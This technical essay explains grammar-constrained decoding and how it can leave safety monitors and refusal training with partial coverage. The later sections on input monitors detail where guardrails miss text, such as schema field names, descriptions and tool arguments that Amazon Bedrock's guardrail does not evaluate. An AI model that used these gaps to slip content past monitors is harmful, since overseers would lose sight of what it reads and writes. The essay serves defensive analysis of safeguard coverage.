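# Why safety monitors and alignment training can miss grammar-constrained output, and how to close the gap

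## How constrained decoding works and which safeguards surround it

Constrained decoding makes a language model answer in a fixed format. At each step, software blocks any output that would break the format, so the finished text is valid JSON (a common format for data that programs exchange), a valid database query, or one item from a short list of permitted answers. Developers use it because other programs read the text, and a missing bracket can make a program that expects JSON fail. The drawback is that the model no longer chooses all of its output, since some characters appear only because the format allowed nothing else.

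That matters for safety because many safeguards were developed for chat, where the model can write any reply and a monitor can reasonably treat the reply as the model's own words. Under a fixed format, that assumption is partly false, to a degree that depends on how the decoding is constrained.

### How a model writes

Language models work in tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of one, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Guidance AI, the project behind the constraint engine llguidance, says that vocabularies usually contain 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. In an example from its documentation, the 39-character piece of JSON `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}` becomes twelve tokens. The word "question" is one token, while "ULTIMATE" takes three. The three characters `":"`, which close a field's name and open its value, are a single token. Token boundaries therefore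 do not line up with the parts of the format, which makes it harder to trace where each part of an output came from.

To write one token, the model reads everything so far (the prompt plus its own output up to that point) and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. For a token *v* with logit ℓ(*v*),

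$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell(v)}}{\sum_{w} e^{\ell(w)}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop ends when the sampler draws a special stop token or the output reaches a length limit.

### From a schema to a mask

Take a help desk that wants a model to turn each customer message into a support ticket. The ticket needs a category, either billing or technical, and a short summary in free text. The developer writes this down as a schema, a description of the fields and allowed values of a JSON object:

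```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "category": { "type": "string", "enum": ["billing", "technical"] },
    "summary": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["category", "summary"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Before the model writes anything, the engine compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that define which strings are valid output. For the ticket, the grammar requires these elements in this order: an opening brace, the field name `"category"`, a colon, one of two quoted words, a comma, the field name `"summary"`, a colon, any JSON string, and a closing brace. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reported that, at launch, compiling took under ten seconds for a typical new schema and up to a minute for a complicated one, after which the service reused the stored result.

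While the model writes, a parser tracks the output's position in the grammar, because the set of valid tokens changes as the output grows. In OpenAI's example, a schema has a single field called `value`. An opening brace is valid as the first character but not after `{"val`.

The engine uses the parser's position to compute the mask, a list that marks each token in the vocabulary as allowed or not. Under the rule in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026), a token is allowed if at least one valid finished text begins with the text so far plus that token. The stop token is allowed only when the text so far is complete.

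The engine then sets the logit of every blocked token to minus infinity, and softmax gives those tokens a probability of zero. What remains is the distribution that *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes, for a set *A* of allowed tokens, as

$$q(v) = \frac{e^{\ell(v)}}{\sum_{w \in A} e^{\ell(w)}} \quad \text{for } v \in A, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The numerator is the same as before, but the denominator is smaller because it sums over only the allowed tokens. This renormalises the distribution, so the probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to one. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) point out in *XGrammar* that the relative probabilities of these tokens do not change.

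An example with made-up numbers shows the effect. A customer demands a refund, and the output so far is `{"category":"`. Suppose for simplicity that only three tokens have a real chance of coming next.

| Next token | Logit | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 3.0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| billing | 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| technical | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Without the constraint, the model would most likely write "refund". The schema has no such category, so the engine blocks it, and the chance of "billing" rises from one in four to nearly three in four. "Billing" is 2.7 times as likely as "technical" in both columns. Before masking, only about a third of the model's probability lay on permitted tokens, a share that *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the feasible mass. The finished ticket doesn't show whether that share was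 a third or 99%.

An engine can also produce valid text without masking by sampling a token, checking it against the grammar, and sampling again if it fails. Guidance AI describes this method too, but a single step can take as many tries as there are tokens in the vocabulary. With a mask, the CPU can check the grammar while the GPU is still computing the logits, so the constraint adds almost no time.

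This matters for safeguards because the model computes its logits exactly as it would for the same text with no grammar in force, and the mask changes them only afterwards. The mask affects the model's internal computation only through the tokens it allows, which the model reads at the next step. Providers also tell the model about the format. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Structured outputs*, the service automatically inserts a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) that explains the expected format. OpenAI trained its model on complicated schemas. Training alone got it to 93% on the company's schema-following benchmark, and constrained decoding raised that to 100%.

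If the engine is exact, any output that runs to completion is valid under the grammar, but *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that this does not guarantee that the output will finish or that its content is correct. A ticket can be valid even if it files a double charge under "technical" or has an abusive summary.

### What the schema decides in a ticket

A finished ticket might look like this:

`{"category":"billing","summary":"Charged twice in May."}`

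It has 56 characters, if the grammar allows no optional spaces. They fall into three groups.

| Part of the ticket | Characters | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| `{"category":"` and `","summary":"` and the final `}` | 27 | The schema fixes them |
| `billing` | 7 | The schema limits the model to two words |
| `Charged twice in May.` and the quotation mark that ends it | 22 | The model, almost freely |

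Nearly half of the ticket is therefore identical in every ticket the help desk produces. Of the category's seven characters, the model chooses only the first, because "billing" and "technical" start with different letters and the first letter determines the rest. The model can write nearly anything in the summary, although JSON requires it to escape quotation marks and line breaks. The closing quotation mark also counts as the model's choice, because the grammar would have accepted it at any earlier point.

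*Decode-Time Grammars* measures this in free bits, the sum over all steps of the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens. A fixed string scores zero, and a choice between two tokens scores one bit. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each token of the summary scores close to 17 bits. The measure depends only on what the mask permits, so the refund example would score one bit no matter how likely the model was to choose one of the two categories without the mask.

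Counting by character hides the fact that a character fixed by the schema is not always a forced token, meaning a token written at a step where the grammar allowed no other. The ticket must start with an opening brace, for example, but several tokens are possible there because the vocabulary contains the brace by itself and also the brace joined to a quotation mark.

JSON typically seems to alternate between rigid and loose stretches, as the ticket does. Guidance AI sorted about two million masks from a benchmark of JSON schemas by the share of the vocabulary each one allowed. About 45% allowed at most 2% of tokens, 54% allowed more than 85%, and only about 1% fell in between.

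### How the method reached the large providers

Constrained decoding dates back to at least 2019. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) cites a paper on constrained inference from that year and several from 2021 that used the technique to produce database queries and output in other formal languages. Its use was limited by slow speed, because the obvious implementation tests every token in the vocabulary against the grammar at every step.

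Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, found a way to do most of that work in advance. They treated the format as a finite-state machine, a set of positions linked by the characters that may come next. For every position they stored the list of tokens that fit, so the engine only has to look up the list at run time. Their example is a decimal number with a vocabulary of five strings: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, everything fits except "A". After the model writes ".2", it can't add a second decimal point, so only "42" and "1" fit. They released the method in an open-source library, Outlines. In the same year, Microsoft published its Guidance library, which Guidance AI credits with making constrained decoding popular.

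Nested JSON requires matching brackets to arbitrary depth, which finite-state machines cannot do. Later engines moved to context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves. Parsing these grammars requires a stack, which records the brackets and fields that are still open. A stack can in principle have infinitely many states, so an engine cannot prepare a list of allowed tokens for each one. XGrammar, by Dong and colleagues, avoids this problem because most tokens can be checked without the whole stack. For a JSON grammar and the 128,000-token vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1, the engine can settle more than 99% of tokens in advance. It has to check the other 1,134 against the full stack during generation, and a further optimisation cuts that number to 120.

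Commercial services adopted the method in 2024. OpenAI had offered a "JSON mode" since 2023, but promised only that the output would be valid JSON, not that it would have the right fields. On August 6, 2024, it launched Structured Outputs, which enforces a developer's schema. In OpenAI's tests of complex schemas, the new GPT-4o model scored 100% with the feature on, while an older GPT-4 model scored less than 40%. OpenAI's announcement credited Outlines and Guidance, among other open-source projects, as inspiration. Guidance AI reports that by May 2025 OpenAI had switched the feature's underlying engine to llguidance.

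Anthropic followed on November 14, 2025 with a public beta for two Claude models, announced in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). The release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026) date general availability on the company's own service to January 29, 2026, while a February 4 update to the announcement adds Amazon's Bedrock cloud. The feature now covers Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

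### Where it runs today

Both companies offer the method in two forms. In the first, the response format, the model's reply to the user is a JSON object, as with the support ticket. The second is the strict tool call. A tool is a function that other software runs when the model calls it, such as a database search or a refund, and strict mode makes the call's arguments match the developer's definition. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, recommends tool calls for connecting a model to other systems and the response format for structuring what a user will see. I think the tool call is more sensitive for safety, because software may act on it before anyone reads it.

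Anyone who runs an open model can also use constrained decoding through a serving program such as vLLM, which handles requests to the model. vLLM's *Structured Outputs* lists XGrammar and Guidance as its engines. vLLM accepts a constraint as a list of choices, a text pattern, a JSON schema, a full grammar, or a schema that applies only inside certain tags. The last form matters for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools over many steps. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a version in which the model writes ordinary prose until it produces a tag that opens a tool call. The engine then applies the grammar for that tool's arguments and stops applying it when they are complete, so a single response can switch between constrained and unconstrained text several times. Reasoning is often left unconstrained, as with Claude, where Anthropic applies the response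 grammar only to the final answer and not to the model's thinking.

Engines also differ in how strictly they enforce a schema. Geng and colleagues ran four open engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories. XGrammar let through at least one invalid output in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. The ranking deserves some caution because the benchmark is in the Guidance project's own repository and the versions date from early 2025, but the results still show that strictness varies. A current commercial service has gaps too. Anthropic warns that a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization, and advises developers to ignore case when comparing values. Someone auditing the support desk should check what the engine enforced before assuming that the output followed the schema.

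### The safeguards around the model

Three kinds of safeguard matter here, and they work in different places.

Monitors are classifiers or rules that run outside the model. Input monitors check what someone sends to the model, and output monitors check what the model returns. Either kind can block a request or response, or flag it for a person to review.

Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers train it on examples until it tends to decline harmful requests, usually in plain words. This training works through the next-token probabilities, which a mask also edits. A mask can therefore block a refusal, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic both let a refusal break the schema.

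Other methods use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes and generates text. Representation-level alignment is training that changes these activations so that the model does not produce harmful content. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the activations without changing them and reports what it detects, such as that the model is processing a dangerous subject.

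How much each of these safeguards protects depends on its coverage, the part of the text in a request and response that it reads and can act on. A safeguard may be able to do one but not the other. An output monitor may read every character of a support ticket, including the 27 that the model never chose, and refusal training may make the model assign high probability to words that the mask then removes. Each safeguard should therefore be assessed on whether it reads the text that the grammar determines and whether it can act on that text.

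## Forced tokens and how far a grammar overrides the model

The schema fixed 27 of the 56 characters in the help desk's ticket, but that count doesn't show how much the schema changed what the model would have written. The model might have written the same colon without a grammar. It might also have written "billing" only because the mask removed a far more likely word. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how many tokens the grammar allowed at a step and how much probability the model had put on them.

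### What makes a token forced

A token is forced when the grammar allows only one token at that step. Masking gives that token a probability of 1, regardless of the model's own scores. In the ticket, the stop token after the closing brace is forced if the grammar allows no trailing spaces, because the object is already complete.

Unlike a forced token, a limited choice still depends on the model, however few the options. At the category field, the mask leaves two words, and the model's probabilities determine which one appears.

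When a developer only requests a format in the prompt, the request shifts the logits, perhaps by a lot, but every token stays available. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* separates the effect of requesting a format from the effect of masking. Six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters answered MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, under three conditions: a plain prompt, a prompt that described a JSON schema, and the schema prompt plus a mask. Describing the schema lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points. For the largest model, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.8% to 47.6%. The last two conditions used the same prompt, so the larger drop comes from the mask. These models are small by current standards, and a model trained on schemas would probably lose less accuracy.

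Developers can also prefill the model's reply, which means writing its first few words and letting the model continue from there. The model doesn't choose those words either, but prefilling uses no mask, and the model can write anything after them.

Finally, a program may check the finished output and discard it if it is invalid. With this method, the sampler draws every token of an accepted output from the model's full distribution. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, describe this as the simplest unbiased way to get valid text. It is impractical for demanding formats because almost every attempt fails.

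### How much the mask changes one step

With *p*(*v*) for the model's probability of token *v*, *A* for the set of allowed tokens and *Z* for the feasible mass, the masking rule from earlier becomes a single division:

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{Z} \quad \text{for } v \in A, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z = \sum_{w \in A} p(w)$$

The usual measure of how far *q* has moved from *p* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of *q*/*p* over tokens drawn from *q*. That ratio is 1/*Z* for every allowed token, so the average is easy to compute:

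$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{v \in A} q(v) \ln \frac{q(v)}{p(v)} = \sum_{v \in A} q(v) \ln \frac{1}{Z} = \ln \frac{1}{Z}$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the model already put all its probability on allowed tokens, the step adds zero. Each halving of the feasible mass adds 0.69 nats.

Suppose that when the output for the ticket has reached `{"category":"`, the model gives "billing" a probability of 0.03, "technical" 0.01, and everything else 0.96. The feasible mass is 0.04, and its negative log is ln 25, or 3.22 nats. After masking, "billing" has a 75% chance and "technical" 25%. In the earlier refund example, the feasible mass was about a third, or 1.09 nats, and "billing" ended up at 73%. The probabilities after masking are nearly the same in both cases, although the mask discarded about two thirds of the model's probability in the refund example and 96% here.

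The constraint cost of an output is the sum of these amounts over all steps. Masking divides the probability of the whole token sequence by the feasible mass at each step, so *e* raised to the constraint cost is the factor by which masking made that exact sequence more likely. For example, a constraint cost of 3.22 nats means masking made the sequence 25 times more likely. Monitors could use the constraint cost as a signal because it measures this increase.

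For a forced token, the feasible mass is the probability the model gave to that token. More invented numbers show that the size of the allowed set does not indicate how far the grammar overrides the model.

| Step in the ticket | Tokens allowed | Feasible mass | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop token, when the model would have stopped anyway | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Stop token, when the model would have added a comment | 1 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
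| Category, for an ordinary billing question | 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Category, in the example above | 2 | 0.04 | 3.22 |

The second row is the worrying case. If the model would have added a warning after the JSON, the grammar prevents it, and the finished ticket is identical to the one in the first row.

How far a grammar overrides the model also depends on what the model has read so far. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* gives an example in which a model must solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and reply with a JSON object containing only the answer. Without the mask, the model would most likely have opened with ordinary prose, so the feasible mass was close to zero for the first few tokens. The constrained answer was 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1. When the model first wrote an unconstrained draft and then produced the JSON with the draft in view, it correctly answered 14. The grammar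 was the same both times, but the draft made the JSON tokens more likely, so the mask was less disruptive. The size of the override therefore depends on the schema, the model and the prompt together.

### Masking differs from conditioning on a valid output

A masked output is not, in general, what the model would have written given that the result had to be valid, because the mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach one.

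*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with a tiny format adapted from earlier work. Valid outputs are strings of five binary digits. A string that starts with 1 may continue in any way, but one that starts with 0 must be 00000. That makes 17 valid strings, 16 of which start with 1. Suppose the model picks each digit by a fair coin flip, so all 32 possible strings are equally likely. Given that the output is valid, each of the 17 should have probability 1/17.

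The grammar allows both digits at the first step, so the mask removes nothing and the sampler picks 0 half the time. After a 0, the grammar forces four more zeros, so 00000 comes out with probability 1/2, more than eight times the correct figure. Each of the other sixteen strings gets 1/32.

The constraint cost reflects this, but only in the steps after the error. The sampling went wrong at the first digit, which has a constraint cost of zero. Each forced zero after it had a probability of one half and adds 0.69 nats, for a total of 2.77, which matches the sixteenfold rise from 1/32 to 1/2. A token's high constraint cost may therefore result from a free choice several steps earlier.

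The correct calculation needs one more quantity. Let *h* be the probability that the model, writing freely from a given point, ends with a valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* derives the exact probability of the next token *v* after a text *s*:

$$p(v \mid s, \text{valid}) = p(v \mid s) \cdot \frac{h(s\,v)}{h(s)}$$

In the example, after writing 0, the model has a 1/16 chance of writing the four more zeros required, so *h* is 1/16. After a 1, every continuation is valid, so *h* is 1. Before the first digit, *h* is the average of the two, 17/32. The correct chance of starting with 0 is therefore 1/2 × 1/16 ÷ 17/32, which is 1/17.

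*Attention Meets Reachability* proves that a masked step matches the correct one exactly when *h* is the same for every allowed token, and that the divergence between them is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest *h* to the smallest. For the first digit, that limit is 2.77 nats, and the actual divergence is about 0.75. Masking probably distorts the choice of the ticket's category very little, because the rest of the object is about equally easy to complete after either word.

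Masking causes more trouble in code, because names often start the same way. Li, Li and Li (2025), in *AdapTrack*, asked a model to complete a call to PyTorch, a machine learning library, that computes the rank of a matrix. The model gave a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which newer versions of the library no longer have, 19.21% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and only 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. The mask allowed the token `matrix`, since other valid names start that way. After `matrix_`, the model put 99.59% of the probability on `rank`, which the mask now blocked, so any token the mask allowed had a surprisal of at least 5.5 nats at that step alone. Under constrained decoding, `matrix_power` became the most likely completion, at 57.70%.

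So a mask can turn something the model would almost never write into its most likely output, with no sign of trouble in the finished text. For a safeguard, this makes structured output weaker evidence of whether the model itself is good or bad.

### What the corrections achieve

Computing *h* exactly would mean adding up the model's probabilities for every valid completion. The number of completions grows exponentially with length, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate *h*.

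Özgü and colleagues train a small model, SHIM, to estimate *h* from information the engine already has: the parser's position, the partly written word, and the candidate token. They generate 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, label each as valid or invalid, and fit SHIM to those labels. During decoding, the engine adds the logarithm of SHIM's estimate for each allowed token to that token's logit.

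They tested it with a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 grammars for short logical formulas. A simple version, a logistic regression, was closer to the correct distribution than plain masking on 12 of them, with less than a quarter of masking's average divergence. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking. ASAp, an older method that records dead ends and steers later samples away from them, took 16.6 seconds and did worse than masking on 11 of the 14 grammars, although it had only 100 samples per grammar to learn from. On four database queries, the logistic regression did better than masking on three and worse on the only one that joined tables. These results are encouraging for small, reusable grammars but provide little evidence about long free-text fields.

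Dang and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which develops a batch of partial outputs in parallel, gives each a weight, and repeatedly copies the ones with high weights. With enough partial outputs, it converges on the correct distribution. They add a better guess at which tokens lead to valid endings, which they compute from a simpler statistical model of text for which the sums are tractable. Their version needed significantly fewer partial outputs than the same procedure built on plain masking.

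When the mask blocks most of the probability at a step, AdapTrack may delete earlier tokens and try another branch. Relative to constrained decoding, this raised accuracy by up to 39% on API calls drawn from real code, and by up to 8% and 6% on two standard programming tests.

None of this appears to be standard in deployed systems. As far as Dang and colleagues know, Outlines, XGrammar and OpenAI's service all mask one step at a time. Unless a provider states otherwise, it is safest to assume that its structured output has the bias.

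### Text that no sampler picked

When only one continuation is possible, running the model to pick it is wasteful, and some engines don't do it. *SGLang* (2023), which describes a serving program for open models, gives the example of the string `{"summary": "`. The string spans several tokens, and only one next token is valid at each point, so the program can process all of them in a single run of the model.

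LMSYS's *Fast JSON Decoding for Local LLMs with Compressed Finite State Machine* (2024) calls this jump-forward decoding. In its example, a schema lists the houses of Hogwarts, and once the model has written "G", the only possible continuation is "ryffindor", so the engine appends it. SGLang can do this by ending the current request and starting a new one with the longer text, reusing the stored computation for the text before the addition. The model then processes the forced text the same way it processes a prompt.

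The engine llguidance has a similar feature called fast-forward tokens. Asadulaev (2026), in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, tested it on six JSON extraction tasks and found that 28% of the output tokens needed no separate model run. His own engine reached 31% and cut the number of runs from 343 to 226. Not every server works this way, and the code documentation in vLLM's *backend guidance* still lists jump decoding as a future addition.

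To produce the ticket, an engine like Asadulaev's would feed `{"category":"` to the model together with the prompt, before any sampling. The model would then pick a category in one decision. The engine would append the rest of that word and `","summary":"`, and the model would write the summary token by token.

Appended tokens skip the sampler but still pass through the network, so they produce activations and influence what comes next. Asadulaev proves that, for a fixed way of splitting the forced text into tokens, appending it gives the same output as feeding it in one token at a time. The run can also produce logits at every appended position, but the engine has to keep all of them, not just the last set, for the constraint cost of the forced text to be measurable.

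Appending also makes a forced opening harder to distinguish from a prefilled one, because both consist of tokens in the model's context that it did not sample. They differ in who supplied the tokens and by what route, which the token sequence alone doesn't show.

### Where the definition needs care

A JSON grammar requires a colon after a field name, so the colon is forced, meaning it would have appeared whatever the model's scores were. A model trained on a lot of JSON would put nearly all its probability on the colon anyway, so the grammar hardly changes anything. Treating the colon as the model's own choice therefore does little harm, but the colon is not evidence about the model, because the output could not have differed.

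Some forced text depends on an earlier choice. Once the model picks "b", for example, the grammar forces the rest of "billing". Those letters are as forced as the field name "category", which appears in every ticket, but the model helped determine the word by picking "b". A record of forced tokens should therefore also show the last real choice before each forced stretch.

A harder problem is that a fixed string can be split into tokens in several ways. Kurt's *Coalescence*, a post from the developers of Outlines, uses the example of a schema with a field called "name". The vocabulary contains `n`, `na`, `nam` and `name`, among other pieces, so there are eight ways to build the four letters. Four tokens are allowed at the first step, so none is forced by the strict definition, even though the text can only be "name".

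Asadulaev avoids the problem by defining forcing on bytes, the units in which computers store text. A position is forced if only one byte can come next, regardless of which tokens exist. This definition is better for testing whether the grammar or the model determined the text. The token-based definition is still the right one for describing what the sampler did, since the sampler chose among four tokens even though its choice couldn't change the text.

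That choice of tokens can affect later output, because the model reads tokens, not letters. Kurt points out that different splits of "name" can change the odds of "John" or "Paul" as the value. In Asadulaev's tests, one run with a different split produced "Just-Luc Moreau" where the model otherwise wrote "Jean-Luc". In an example from Beurer-Kellner (2024), a model describes a person in JSON. Under a strict token-level constraint, the split changed, the age went from 32 to 35, and an occupation field replaced the gender field. Other behaviour that depends on context, including refusals, could also be sensitive to the split.

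Engines are designed to avoid this by splitting forced text as the model's tokenizer normally would. SGLang splits the entire text again after each jump, which LMSYS says adds about 4% to the computation. According to its source code, llguidance fast-forwards tokens only if the tokenizer guarantees a standard split.

A single token can also be partly forced. LMSYS notes that models tend to end a string with one token that holds both the closing quotation mark and the comma after it. In the ticket, the summary might end with a token made of a quotation mark and a brace, where the model chose to end the summary and the grammar required the brace. Labeling the whole token as chosen or forced would be inaccurate, so an exact record has to label individual characters or bytes.

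The set of allowed tokens can depend on the length limit as well as the schema. Asadulaev's engine calculates how many tokens it needs to finish the object and blocks any token that would leave too little room. Under tight limits, all 90 outputs were valid with this rule, compared with 3 of 90 without it. But the rule can make the engine close a text field early. With a limit of 32 tokens, one event record had a blank venue, a blank city and an empty list of attendees. The schema allowed any text in those fields, so someone who checked only the schema would conclude that the model had left them blank.

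## Input monitors and the schema they may not read

The constraint cost measures how much the mask restricts the model, but a schema also adds words that the model reads. An input monitor that doesn't read those words is checking a different request from the one the model answers.

The argument that this leaves a gap has three premises:

1. A schema contains natural language that someone chose, such as field names, descriptions and allowed values.
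2. That language influences the model's answer or appears in it.
3. Some input monitors read only the text of the messages.

If all three premises hold, some text that shapes the answer reaches the model unchecked, unless the same words also appear in a message. The first premise is easy to confirm, and experiments support the second for field names. The third depends on the product and on how the developer connected it.

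### How a schema's words reach the model

In the help desk's schema, the developer chose four words: "category", "billing", "technical" and "summary". A schema can also hold a description of each field, such as "one neutral sentence, without the customer's name". Such instructions are normal practice. Google Cloud's *Output terstruktur*, the Indonesian edition of its guide to structured output, recommends using descriptions to state what each field is for, and Google says the model uses both the names and the descriptions when it generates a response.

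Field names and allowed values can reach the model through its output. When the model starts writing the summary, `"summary":"` is already in its context, even if nobody showed it the schema. Descriptions never appear in the output, so they can influence the model only if the provider includes them in its input. They probably don't affect the mask either, since Anthropic reuses a stored grammar when only a description changes.

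Providers do give the model this text. Anthropic does so through the system prompt it adds, and Google Cloud's *Structured output* states that the schema's size counts towards the input token limit. Microsoft says that tool definitions also go directly to the model when the tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and other software.

Google also tells developers not to repeat the schema in the prompt, because doing so may lower output quality. The advice is reasonable, but following it removes the only copy of the schema that a monitor could see if it reads only message text.

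### Field names as instructions

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) tested whether a field name can work as an instruction. Seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters solved problems from MATH500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They answered in JSON with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and XGrammar enforced the schema.

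Le gave the reasoning field either the neutral name `steps` or the name "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The prompt also described the schema. This let Le put the long name in the prompt, in the enforced schema, in both or in neither. Some of the accuracy figures on GSM8K, in percent, were:

| Model | Neither | Enforced schema only | Prompt only | Both |
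|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.27 | 89.08 | 84.15 | 88.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.38 | 69.83 | 77.03 | 76.72 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.40 | 15.39 | 13.65 | 23.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.50 | 48.45 | 63.46 | 68.46 |

The first two columns matter most for input monitors because the prompts in those conditions were identical. A monitor that read only the prompt would have found no difference between them. Yet the enforced name changed accuracy for all seven models by more than chance would explain, raising it for five and lowering it for two.

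The effect is hard to predict. Llama-3.2-3B lost 12 points when the instruction was only in the enforced schema and gained 8 when it was in both the schema and the prompt. In the first case, the prompt contained one field name and the decoder forced another, so the mismatch may have caused some of the loss.

The evidence from MATH500 is weaker. Only two of the seven schema-only effects there were distinguishable from zero, and both were losses. Le's main runs always took the most likely token. In repeat runs with random sampling, the DeepSeek model's 6-point gain on GSM8K became a 13-point loss, but the large effects on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B remained.

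Le tested one rewording of one field name, on small models and mathematics problems, and did not test descriptions or allowed values. Le's results support the second premise, which requires only that text outside the messages can change what a model writes. The experiment doesn't show whether a schema's wording can change a model's response to a harmful request, because it used only mathematics problems.

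The constraint cost would not reveal this kind of influence. Once the field name is in the context, the mask may allow every token the model wants to write, so the value has a cost of zero even though it depends on the name. Le derives a condition under which a name's advantage is sure to survive masking. Let *R*(*k*) be the model's expected accuracy when it writes freely after the field name *k*, with invalid output counted as wrong, and let *C*(*k*) be the expected constraint cost of the value. Masking changes the expected accuracy by at most the square root of *C*(*k*)/2, so the instructional name *k*₁ stays ahead of the neutral name *k*₀ if

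$$R(k_1) - R(k_0) > \sqrt{\frac{C(k_1)}{2}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(k_0)}{2}}$$

If the cost is 0.02 nats under both names, each square root is 0.1, and the condition guarantees that the instructional name's lead survives only if it exceeds 20 percentage points. A smaller lead may also survive, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the cost is zero, any lead survives. Le did not measure the terms in the condition.

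### What Amazon's guardrail evaluates

The clearest public evidence for the third premise comes from Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that runs models from several companies. Developers can attach a guardrail, which filters harmful content, prompt attacks, denied topics, blocked words and sensitive information. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* lists what the guardrail evaluates when a request uses tools.

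| Part of the request or response | Does the guardrail evaluate it? |
|---|---|
| Tool definitions, including descriptions and input schemas | No |
| Tool results that the application returns | No |
| Tool arguments that the model generates | No |
| Text of prompts, system prompts and model responses | Yes |

If the help desk files its tickets through a strict tool call, the guardrail reads the customer's message but not the schema's field names, descriptions or allowed values. It doesn't read the finished ticket either, which is a problem for output monitoring. If the help desk uses a response format instead, the guardrail does evaluate the ticket, because it comes back as response text. AWS's list covers only tools, so it doesn't show whether the guardrail reads a response-format schema.

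The "yes" in the last row has exceptions. Developers can mark parts of a message with a field called `guardContent`, for example to check only the latest turn of a conversation. AWS says that once any message contains marked content, the guardrail skips everything unmarked in the messages. But in an example on the same page, a word filter still evaluates unmarked text, so the exclusion seems to depend on the filter.

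The guardrail ignores a system prompt that has no marked content, which is a stricter rule than the table suggests. If a developer copies the schema into an ordinary system prompt, the model receives it but the guardrail doesn't evaluate it unless the copy is marked. If the system prompt has marked content and the messages have none, the guardrail evaluates the marked part of the system prompt and all of the message text.

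Bedrock can also report the guardrail's coverage in an optional record called the trace, which gives the number of characters evaluated and the total. In AWS's example, the guardrail evaluated 39 of 72 characters, or 54%. These figures match the sample request, which contains a marked sentence of 39 characters, "Create a playlist of heavy metal songs.", and an unmarked sentence of 33, "Only answer with a list of songs."

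This count is a ready measure of coverage, but it's unclear what the total includes. In the example, the total equals the length of the message text, and AWS doesn't specify whether tool definitions ever count towards it. Say a customer writes "I was charged twice in May. Please refund one payment.", which has 54 characters, and the help desk's schema has 183 characters without spaces. The measured coverage would then depend on whether the total is 54, for the message alone, or 237, with the schema included.

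| Text included in the total | Characters | Coverage if the guardrail reads only the message |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 54 | 100% |
| Message and the four words the developer chose | 85 | 64% |
| Message and the whole schema | 237 | 23% |

The middle figure is probably the most useful because it leaves out standard vocabulary such as "type" and "properties". None of the three figures measures influence, and a short description could matter more than a long message.

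### Coverage depends on the connection

The text a guardrail checks can depend on which program calls it. agentgateway, a proxy between applications and models, can send traffic to Bedrock's guardrail. According to agentgateway's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, the check on a request covers the system prompt, message text and tool results by default, and developers can add tool-call arguments. The same guardrail does not check tool results sent through Amazon's own chat interface.

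The way a monitor is connected can also limit what it checks. Fiddler, a company that sells monitoring software, offers a check for personal data and secrets that works with the same proxy. Fiddler's *AgentGateway Guardrails* explains that the proxy sends only the role and text of each message, so Fiddler's classifier can't read the schema, however good it is.

Microsoft and Google are less explicit than AWS about schemas. Microsoft's Foundry platform can scan the prompt, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks are in preview and work only for agents. Microsoft's definitions of these four scan points don't mention response schemas or tool definitions, and "the prompt sent to a model" could either include or exclude them. In a guide to the older version of the platform, Microsoft specifies that the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm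 work on the latest user message, which would leave out a schema sent in a separate field.

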